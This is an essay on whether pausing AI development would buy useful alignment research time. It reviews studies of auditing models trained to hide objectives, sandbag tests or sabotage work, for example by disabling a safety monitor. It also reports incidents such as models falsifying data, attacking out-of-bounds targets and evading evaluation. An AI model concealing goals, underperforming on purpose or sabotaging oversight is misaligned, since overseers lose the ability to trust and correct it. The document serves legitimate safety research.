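The AI Futures Project published *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, the day after releasing the scenario. *Plan A* notes that many of the projects matter only if the world has slowed AI down massively. One is to write specific rules for how persuasive an AI system may be, which would require distinguishing teaching from manipulation. Another is to work out how to spend a defence budget of $100 trillion in the mid-2030s on protection against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and other threats. Researchers could also study how often past international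 agreements decayed.

Several of the projects would help governments decide how to slow AI down. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in the computing available for AI research would make an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Governments choosing between a limit on computing and some other rule would need to know whether the slowdown would be closer to 6 times or 3.5 times before signing anything.

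Verification technology has to exist early for a similar reason. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the equipment for monitoring data centres under the deal would take one to two years to prepare, which is at least as long as the lead the roadmap assumes. The equipment would do little for AI safety without an agreement, but governments that can't check on each other may never agree to slow down, so people have to start work on it before they know whether it will be useful. The roadmap would also have AI systems work on verification once they are good enough, in the hope of extending a company's few months.

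In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter does not describe what research would be done during a slowdown. Starting with the tools is reasonable, given how long they take to build. But if the tools are ready in two years and the research plans aren't, governments could waste the first part of a slowdown.

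### What developers want the time for

Earlier calls for a pause had always left Amodei asking what anyone would do with the extra time. In September, he gave four uses for it: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* both list these uses.

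Of these, only testing a new model clearly requires a developer to hold that model back. Much of the other work, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), can continue on existing models.

A general slowdown can still help with all four by giving researchers more time to finish their work before the dangerous models arrive. As an example of the danger, Amodei cites an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. A slowdown that added a year or two would at least double the time researchers have to prevent this. An interpretability project that needs eighteen months would then be finished in time, even though the slowdown didn't make the project itself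 easier.

Amodei describes pacing as ensuring that companies take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Somebody therefore has to decide how much time is adequate. They could set a number of weeks in advance or wait for a particular result.

### Waiting for a research result

An *exit condition* is a finding or milestone, set in advance, that ends or extends a pause. Pachocki proposed one for the whole industry in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. Developers would agree not to build models beyond a shared limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. They would then set another limit and another milestone.

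Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it did not see in training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so a score of 0 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
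|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A later upgrade | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Next expected range | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

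The scores come from tests on OpenAI's own code. The probabilities are geometric means, calculated as e^(−x) for a score of x, assuming the scores use natural logarithms. They show that a small change in prediction can accompany a large change in what a model can do. OpenAI did not know beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the next range but does not know what they will be, and also expects the main ways of auditing alignment to get worse there. This is the reason for agreeing on a limit before anyone reaches that range.

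Perplexity would be an imperfect basis for the limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the improvement came after the initial training on large amounts of text. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki accepts this problem and would use other measurements too. Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it had OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens in the same way. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

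Developers stop when they reach the limit and may continue once the milestone is met, so research matters more than it does in a pause of fixed length. Suppose set-up takes S weeks and the necessary research takes R. A fixed pause of T weeks leaves T − S weeks for research, and development then resumes whether or not the research has succeeded. A pause that ends only when the research succeeds lasts S + R weeks. If set-up takes six weeks and research takes twenty, developers at the limit wait 26 weeks. A research agenda that removed the need for set-up would let them resume six weeks earlier.

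Developers can also start the research before they reach the limit. If they meet the milestone before then, nobody has to wait. The leading company has a particular interest in starting early, since it will probably reach a shared limit first and lose its lead while the others catch up. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to fund the research even if it didn't care much about the risk.

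A badly chosen milestone could make the pause permanent. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learn to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. If the milestone required such a theory, the pause might prevent developers from building the systems they needed to reach it. Researchers could plausibly reach a better milestone with the models they are allowed to have. Pachocki's example is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning, a method Pachocki considers less and less reliable.

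Other plans have exit conditions that involve little or no alignment research. In the *AI 2040* scenario, companies resume building stronger models in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal the models. AI Futures Project notes that the companies could stay paused for longer if they were not confident, but that the plan depends on the two sides eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. The same group mentions proposals for an indefinite halt that would end with progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors, or ways to enhance human intelligence. Each condition would need a different research programme, so people can't prepare properly for a halt until they know what would end it.

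Pachocki's proposal lacks many of these details. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. "A successor to current monitors" is also too vague to determine whether a company has met the requirement. Developers would have to agree on how much misbehaviour a new monitor may miss, who tests it, and whether it must work on models from every company. They would do better to settle this before any of them reaches the limit, because a company already waiting with a valuable model has a strong reason to argue for an easier test.

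## The cases for stopping first and for expecting little from a pause

David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the Mila lab in Montreal, wants a pause, but in *What happens after we stop AI* (2026) he would leave nearly all such details until development has stopped. On this view, nobody needs a research agenda before a pause. Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of models, opposed a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), partly because she expected researchers to do poor work during one. If she is right, a research agenda won't be of much use once the pause begins.

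### Putting out the fire

Krueger compares AI development to a burning house. The owner puts out the fire first, and only then checks for smouldering, assesses the damage, works out how the fire started and decides whether to use the stove again. Krueger thinks most people could likewise agree to stop AI. They disagree much more about what AI should do in society, and Krueger expects the public to need a while to learn enough about AI to decide. A detailed plan for afterwards could start those arguments early and divide people who would otherwise support a stop.

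The analogy suits the indefinite global pause that Krueger wants. In a companion post, *Stop AI*, Krueger argues that nobody has a dependable plan for staying in control of AI as it becomes superhuman. Someone who believes this doesn't need to set an end date for the pause, just as firefighters don't decide in advance when to turn off their hoses.

A temporary pause needs an exit condition. Without one, whoever decides when to resume will do so under pressure from companies that are losing money and from people who never wanted development to resume. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett found that earlier moratoriums generally either ended quickly, as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974 did, or turned into indefinite bans. An AI pause without an exit condition might therefore end before researchers had learned much, or continue long after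 they had learned enough.

Krueger replies that a plan would be good to have, but its absence shouldn't prevent a pause. The worry is reasonable, since people can always ask for a more detailed plan, and those who profit from continuing have every reason to do so. But writing a research agenda doesn't oblige anyone to wait for it, and it would answer Amodei's old question about what the time is for. A reader of Krueger's essay raised a similar objection, that stopping AI with no plan would be bad policy when companies had already deployed so much of it and invested so heavily. The reader also thought it easier to rally people behind a hopeful future than behind a promise to make things worse more slowly.

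### What would a long halt be for?

MIRI also wants a long halt, but its proposal is much more detailed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those of more than 10^22. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades.

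Researchers could write their agenda after the halt began, as with the ten-year slowdown in Plan A, because six weeks of set-up would take up less than 1% of a twenty-year halt. The halt itself would need much more preparation. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. After a little more than four years at that rate, a training run too small to require monitoring could produce a model as capable as the largest one the agreement allowed at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as large training runs. They also think governments need measures that are ready to negotiate and adopt quickly when leaders decide to act. MIRI calls the necessary technical, legal and institutional infrastructure an "Off Switch" and wants governments to build it before they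 agree to a halt.

People at MIRI have suggested different uses for a pause. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems, experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls existed against misuse. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. But according to a reader's comment on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, two of MIRI's leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people. Preparing for that kind of halt would probably mean studying biology or neuroscience rather than writing a plan for auditing models.

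The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest would give alignment researchers more to do, but their proposed agreement would also limit experiments. Researchers could keep using existing models but couldn't train a new one with more computing than the limit allows. Training GPT-4 took roughly twenty times that limit, though better algorithms now get more out of each operation. Some safety research might also count as forbidden work on algorithms.

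One commenter on the proposal accepted that a halt might have to last decades, but not that it must, and objected that a ban on AI research would also slow alignment research. That delay could matter a lot if alignment turns out to be solvable sooner. Another commenter expected safety researchers to get exceptions by showing the governing body that they needed more computing. The researchers would then want a written agenda after all, because they would have to explain which experiments they planned, how much computing each required and why a smaller model wouldn't do.

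The agreement would also rule out much of what the alignment roadmap prepares for, which is a pause late enough for AI systems to do most of the research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve the hard problems quickly, and think that more capable ones would be dangerous to build. They also want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. However, MIRI's list of open questions includes which research a US government AI project should have ready for its AI systems to do, in case such a project goes ahead despite MIRI's opposition.

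### Problems that remain after alignment

Michael Dickens, who criticised safety plans in which every step has to succeed, also doubts that anyone will solve what he calls *post-alignment problems* by studying them directly if AI transforms the world within ten years. These problems could arise even if developers solved alignment. Malevolent people could misuse AI, workers could lose their jobs permanently, and AI systems could mistreat animals or act on a moral mistake that people had failed to notice.

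Some of the problems resemble philosophical questions on which people have made very little progress in 300 years. Researchers often can't tell how much progress they have made, and solving one problem usually doesn't help with the others. If researchers had a 50% chance of solving each of seven such problems, and the chances were independent, their chance of solving all seven would be less than 1%.

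Dickens therefore prefers to look for ways to make it more likely that somebody eventually solves these problems, and tentatively concludes that a pause is the best one. AI companies are at least working on alignment, but they mostly ignore the problems that come after it. The argument's weakness, as Dickens admits, is that most people don't care much about wild animals or AI welfare either, so they might not use the extra time to work on these questions.

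Another option is to build AI of roughly human ability and have it solve the problems before anyone builds something stronger. Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so this plan would also need a pause at the right moment. A reader replied that an aligned superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people. That may be true, but Dickens had already pointed out that knowing the right answer is different from acting on it. Factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong.

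Eight extra weeks would do almost nothing for research of this kind. Several years might help, though the researchers could start now, as with the theory programme. Krueger's hopes for a pause also concern society more than technical research, and include better collective decision-making, a way to set the pace of AI in the public interest, and new rights, such as the right to appeal to a person against an important decision. Legislators could grant the right of appeal now without pausing AI development. Learning to govern the pace of AI probably depends more on extra time, since the technology may otherwise change faster than institutions can decide how to respond.

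### Does alignment research need stronger models?

Scher and colleagues want alignment researchers to build up years of success while nobody trains stronger models. In a 2023 essay, Belrose gave reasons to doubt that they could. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they observe how it behaves, correct it and check the result. Belrose thought a pause would break this cycle by confining researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

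Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. She thought this work had achieved very little and popularised some misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which researchers would accept plausible but false theories because no experiment could refute them.

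People who replied at the time questioned both the history and its relevance. Belrose had cited a review by Rohin Shah to support the claim that "assistance games", a pre-2020 research programme on AI that learns what people want, were mostly irrelevant to modern AI. Shah answered that this misrepresented his view, but Alex Turner, whom Belrose had also cited, did think assistance games were mostly irrelevant. Another researcher in the discussion valued one year of current progress above ten years of pre-2018 work, which supports Belrose's low opinion of the early research.

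But even if the early work was poor, it may be a bad guide to what a pause would produce. Very few people worked on alignment then, and they didn't know which kind of AI would succeed. Researchers in a pause would know much more and would still have the existing models. One commenter guessed that GPT-4 alone could support hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. Others noted that researchers still understood the insides of only much smaller models. Belrose replied that she expected research of considerably lower quality, not a literal return to pure theory.

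Commenters also pointed out that a pause would hold back AI abilities along with alignment research, so alignment might progress more slowly each year and still be further along when dangerous models arrived. The pause would add years of research before that point, and even much slower progress in those years would be a gain. Belrose's argument therefore counts against a pause only if alignment progress nearly stops during it, or if the pause does enough damage elsewhere to outweigh the gain.

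### Could a pause make things worse?

Belrose thought the damage from a pause would outweigh the gain. Most proposals for a pause let companies keep developing better chips, and the amount of computing a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, developers could buy 16 times as much computing for the same money after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve very suddenly, leaving researchers little time to notice and correct mistakes.

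This is a serious objection to a long pause that ends carelessly, but not to a short pause. At the same rate, chips improve by about 4% in eight weeks and 15% in six months. Scher and colleagues propose tracking chips and limiting the size of training runs to reduce the problem in a long halt, though governments would still have to lift the limits gradually. Belrose doubted that governments would manage this, and expected the end of a pause to become a political fight with little connection to the state of the research.

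The value of research during a pause also depends on how much risk the research could remove. In the discussion of her essay, Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2%, and the chance that an effective global pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40%. On those figures, even perfect alignment research could not justify a global pause. Greenblatt estimates a 75% risk of AI takeover if almost nobody makes an effort to prevent it, which leads to a very different conclusion. Better research plans would do little to settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about how dangerous AI is and how enforcing a pause would change governments.

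*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* gives a more recent version of the sceptical view. It reports a conversation between its author, who favoured a pause, and antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Antra called doing the science during a pause "a pipe dream". Antra argued that anyone who secretly broke the rules would gain a great deal, and doubted that governments could restrict training for more than three or four years. Antra also thought politics would make a pause almost impossible to lift. The last two claims seem to conflict, but both could be true if law-abiding developers stayed paused while others cheated.

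Antra then gave odds they considered optimistic: a 50% chance that an incident leads to good regulation and a 50% chance that it leads to rules that permanently damage the prospects for alignment. Suppose good rules lower the risk by G points and bad rules raise it by B points. At even odds, regulation is worth attempting only if G is larger than B. If preparation raised the chance of good rules to 70%, regulation would be worth attempting if B were less than about 2.3 times G.

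The author replied in a similar spirit that people have to work out a well-targeted plan before the next serious incident, because without one politicians are more likely to respond badly. Even so, the author came away more wary of pausing. A research agenda would mainly increase G, by making good use of the time. The odds of good rules depend more on whether somebody has drafted them, so lawyers and policy researchers may have more urgent preparation to do than alignment researchers.

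### What existing models can teach now

Belrose claimed that GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned, which would have left researchers with little to do until stronger models arrived. It is much harder to call recent models well aligned. Scher and colleagues describe models that lie to users and exploit unintended solutions to tasks despite their developers' best efforts, and OpenAI's agents have since attacked another company unprompted. Researchers can study these faults and try to repair them without training more capable models, which is one reason to agree with Amodei that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023.

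It is less clear how long the supply of useful experiments would last. If the guess of five years for GPT-4 was about right, researchers could not have run out during a pause of a few months, but they might have during a pause of ten years. With AI assistance, they would run out sooner. At the speeds Greenblatt estimated for safety research, 1.9 to 5.1 times the ordinary rate, five years of work would take about 1 to 2.6 years. Recent models probably offer more to study than GPT-4 did, but Belrose's objection still becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts.

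Research on existing models also can't show whether alignment methods will work once models are better than the people supervising them, which is one of the most important questions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an interview recorded in June 2026 that AI companies' plans for aligning superintelligence might work. But all their evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways, and Irving expects a significant change when models surpass their supervisors.

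Irving gave an example of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new task. His team at DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, and then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but would write racist poems. The team could see the failure and change the training, but with a superintelligent model they might not get another chance.

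Belrose may be right that researchers need stronger models to learn some things, but building those models could itself cause a disaster. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is trying to avoid this risk by using theory and scaled-down experiments that imitate the problems of supervising a more capable system. Theory did badly before 2020, but Irving thinks AI can now speed it up by proposing conjectures, looking for counterexamples and checking proofs. Showing that an alignment method has a fundamental flaw would also be useful, because developers could abandon it and governments would have a better reason to slow down.

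Irving also suggested a way to use a pause of a few months without making new discoveries. Developers could move people and computing from capabilities to safety, and use safer algorithms that run two to ten times more slowly. These algorithms would probably be too slow to use in a race. During a pause, researchers who had already tested them could tell developers which ones were worth the loss of speed.

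### Choosing a project

For someone who accepts the case for stopping first, the most useful work today is work that makes a stop possible. That might mean finding ways to locate AI chips and check how their owners use them, writing emergency plans for governments, or explaining the risks to the public. Most technical research could wait until a long halt had begun. The main exception is research on how to tell when AI development could safely resume, because a government asked to stop will probably want to know what it is waiting for, even if Krueger would not require an answer before stopping.

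Belrose's argument supports experiments on the strongest models available now, with results that developers can use in the next models. In practice this is close to low-investment planning, though her reason was that researchers should keep learning from new models. Irving would move more safety researchers from AI companies to governments and non-profits, since the companies already employ many of them and each additional one adds less.

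Neither view gives much reason to reject the eight-week audit. Belrose objected to keeping researchers away from stronger models, but auditors who delay a release are studying one of the strongest models in existence, and the developer can use their findings when it trains the next one. Krueger and MIRI can leave research planning until later because they want a halt that lasts many years. Eight weeks is too short to plan the research after the pause begins, so a researcher deciding whether to prepare an audit mainly needs to know how much more the auditors would find with the extra time.

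## Do audits find more when auditors get more time?

In an audit, "more time" can mean three things. Auditors may get more *access*, such as to the model's internals or its training data. They may get more *labour*, meaning more hours of work from people or AI systems. Or they may get more *calendar time* for steps that must be done in order, which is the only one of the three that requires a developer to wait.

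In the invented figures above, the deep audit's value rose from 5 to 40 with eight more weeks, as if time alone caused the whole improvement. Experiments on audits suggest that access and labour each account for part of such improvements, and the effect of calendar time alone is still largely a guess.

### How an audit works

Suppose a model keeps adding chocolate to recipes that don't need it. The auditors begin by listing possible explanations, such as odd recipes in the training data or a goal that adding chocolate helps the model achieve. They include the ordinary explanations because most of the misalignment Anthropic has seen appears to come from understandable mistakes in training.

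The auditors then test the model's behaviour by asking for hundreds of recipes, changing who seems to be asking, and noting when the chocolate appears. Asking the model about a hidden goal probably won't reveal it, so they also try indirect methods. They can force an answer to begin with words the model would normally avoid (called prefilling), or make the model write the user's next message instead of its own.

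If auditors have the training data, they search it for anything that could have taught the habit. They might find articles claiming that the programs used to score AI answers give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. That would suggest the model adds chocolate to get higher scores. They can test this explanation with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates the model's internal activity into features, many of which match concepts a person would recognise. If a feature related to scoring is active whenever the model writes a recipe, the explanation becomes more plausible.

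It could still be a coincidence, so the auditors test the suspected cause by weakening the feature and checking whether the chocolate disappears. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes Anthropic doing the reverse, strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The auditors could also retrain the model without the suspicious articles, but this is slower and costs more.

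Finally, the auditors report what they found, how confident they are and what they didn't check. They may return to the list of explanations after any of these steps. An auditor who can only chat with the model can make the list and probe the model's behaviour, but can't search the data, look inside the model or change it.

### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment called *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. VentureBeat reports that researchers taught a version of Claude that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have 52 biases, all of which the researchers had invented. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and to Python code with variable names written in an unusual way. The researchers trained the model to seek high scores from reward models rather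 than do what people wanted, and then trained it to hide this when asked. Building the model took several months.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and did not find it, despite a lot of effort.

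Researchers could find the model's hidden objective in more than one way. The model had learned to conceal the objective when writing as the assistant but not when writing the user's side of the conversation, where it sometimes revealed the objective in full. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features tied to the objective, which were active even during harmless requests.

Samuel Marks, one of the lead authors, described audits like these as taking a team a few days. Three teams found a deliberately concealed goal in much less than eight weeks, which weakens the case for giving auditors that long. But this model's goal may have been unusually easy to find. Its 52 biases gave auditors many chances to notice something strange, and its training data contained the explanation. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might not contain an explanation.

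The experiment is also small. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The case for access therefore depends on whether other experiments produce similar results.

### How much does access help?

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem: detecting models that *sandbag*, or do worse on a test than they could. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

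In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours, about a week for four people. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They judged only one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three expected from coin tosses. They were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, and it was one of the two sandbaggers.

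The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training that same sandbagger on a single correct demonstration made its scores jump, and the team changed its verdict. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger and finished with two correct verdicts out of five. The improvement came mainly from being able to train the models, since the team had already spent 160 hours on other methods.

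Even with the extra hours, the blue team did not run every check. It never trained the second sandbagger on the hacking tasks where it was underperforming, and it never trained one of the harmless models at all. Taylor and colleagues ran these checks later and concluded that the team would probably have caught the sandbagger and become less suspicious of the harmless model. The team might then have scored four out of five, although choosing the right check is easier when one already knows the answer. Another person could probably have run these checks during the same week, so they are better evidence for adding people than for a delay.

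*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about the value of access to a model's internals. The researchers built 56 models by combining 14 hidden behaviours with different training methods, then gave an AI agent various tools to investigate them. Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Tools for looking inside the models helped with some models, but the best tools didn't need access to the internals. For the hardest models to audit, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

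One difference is that the agent in this benchmark could not search the training data or train the models. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave AI agents the puzzle that the four human teams had faced, and found that data search and interpretability tools were key to solving it. Access seems to help a lot when it lets auditors use a method that suits the hidden behaviour, and very little otherwise.

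Auditors probably can't answer some questions without deep access to a company's internal systems. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tried to cheat on tests and conceal misbehaviour. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had noticed, but worried that a later model might behave better in tests only because it had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators need such access to rule this out, and that ordinary testing before release isn't enough. This is an experienced evaluator's judgement and not an experimental result, but it fits what happened to the team that had only an API.

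### Labour and calendar time

The best evidence about labour also comes from Anthropic's agents. A single agent solved the 2025 puzzle in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

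1 − 0.87^k.

If a correct answer were always recognised, four independent agents would find it 43% of the time and ten would find it 75% of the time. Anthropic's large group of agents did about as well as four independent ones. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the process for combining their findings sometimes discarded the right answer. In both cases, adding more agents of the same kind would bring smaller and smaller gains.

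Trying different methods may help more than repeating one. In the AuditBench experiments, an agent using only chat identified a model's habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64 runs. When the agent could also read summaries of automated test conversations, it identified the habit in 41. But the same summaries distracted it from a hidden concern for animal welfare, which it found in 60 of 64 runs without them and 37 with them. An audit that ran the agent both with and without the summaries would have done well on both behaviours.

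A better tool can also do some of the work. The most successful tool, which reached 58%, used a second AI model to write up to 100 varied pieces of text for the target model to continue. When the agent had to write these itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of development, on 12 models set aside for the purpose, to make their tools usable by the agent. Auditors can do that work on old models long before a pause.

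None of these results shows how much more an audit would find in eight weeks than in one. Sheshadri and colleagues stopped every investigation after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, so they can compare tools but not audits of different lengths. In the sandbagging game, the hours and the permitted methods changed together, so the effect of extra time can't be separated from the effect of the methods.

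The evidence for calendar time is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had three days with the model, long enough for 30,000 runs of one simulated research task. The model falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 runs without a special warning about the harm that bad data could do, and in none of the 20,000 runs with one. Apollo still did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it found as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, and more runs of the same task would not have removed its doubt. Its reasons included the short testing period and evaluation awareness.

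The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked out-of-bounds targets, such as the suppliers of open-source software. But it often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the Institute could not tell whether it would attack real targets too. The Institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model. The Institute could plan these experiments only after seeing the first results, so they needed calendar time. It is unclear whether they would have changed the decision to release Astra.

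These findings change how much a delay would help. If full access and well-tested tools raised the value of a one-week audit from 5 points to 20, and an eight-week audit were still worth 40, the extra seven weeks would add 20 points instead of 35. That is still a large gain, but auditors should ask for full access first, because a developer can grant it without delaying anything.

### Can AI auditors do the work in hours?

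Auditors may not need eight weeks if AI systems can run an audit in an afternoon. Anthropic says it developed auditing agents partly because there are far too many possible behaviours for researchers to test by hand. The company used such agents in its audits of Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. The researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and added two harmless models. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then used the results to classify all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. The auditor put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to harm the company at more than 97%.

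The agent alone exposed only one of the three models. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, and usually flagged them in its summaries of individual conversations. But its overall report omitted these examples, and the two models' average scores were similar to those of the harmless models. The human caught both models by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

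Nobody can read 2,100 transcripts in two hours, which would allow about three and a half seconds for each. The auditor could rely on a small selection because the saboteurs did not try to hide. If a model misbehaved more subtly, people might have to read many more transcripts. At five minutes each, all 2,100 would take one person 175 hours, or more than four weeks of work. Seven people could finish in a little over three days. The reading is limited mostly by labour, so a company in a hurry could pay more people to do it.

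Interpreting the transcripts is harder to divide. Suppose each round of an audit consists of running a test, interpreting the result and choosing the next test, and has a 10% chance of exposing the hidden goal. The table shows how often the auditors would succeed, assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks.

| Time for each round | One week | Eight weeks | Gain from seven more weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
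| 3 days | 10% (1 round) | 75% (13 rounds) | 65 points |
| 1 day | 41% (5 rounds) | 99% (40 rounds) | 58 points |
| 2 hours | 88% (20 rounds) | nearly 100% (160 rounds) | 12 points |

If AI cuts a round from three days to one, a short audit becomes much better, but the extra weeks remain almost as valuable. The extra weeks lose most of their value only when a round takes a couple of hours, and people would then have to check and interpret each result in that time. The 10% chance is invented, and in practice it would probably fall as auditors used up their best ideas. If the model can evade every method the auditors have, the chance is zero, and neither faster rounds nor more time will help.

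AI auditors have probably improved a lot since these experiments. The AuditBench agent was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. But the models under audit have improved too. Developers also have to consider whether they can trust the auditor. Treutlein and colleagues point out that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and that in the worst case such a model could deliberately undermine the assessment. As developers hand more of the audit to AI, they have more need for someone to check its findings.

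In the next few audits, AI will probably save most of the time spent writing and running tests, but much less of the time spent deciding what the results mean. Eight weeks therefore seems longer than an audit needs to find an obvious problem, though it may still be reasonable for a model that seems well behaved but could be hiding something.

### How long have outside auditors had?

The table gives published testing times for some major models. The last row comes from OpenAI's system card for Astra, and the others come from miclchen's list.

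| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
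| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

The evaluators in the table typically had about a week. The three entries from 2026 are all short, but they involve different evaluators and different kinds of test, so they don't establish a trend. Evaluators also spent much of this time on questions other than hidden goals. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, and METR did not assess GPT-5's alignment during the three weeks it had. Outsiders have therefore had even less time for deep audits than the table shows.

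Longer arrangements began in the second half of 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a three-week review with deep access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

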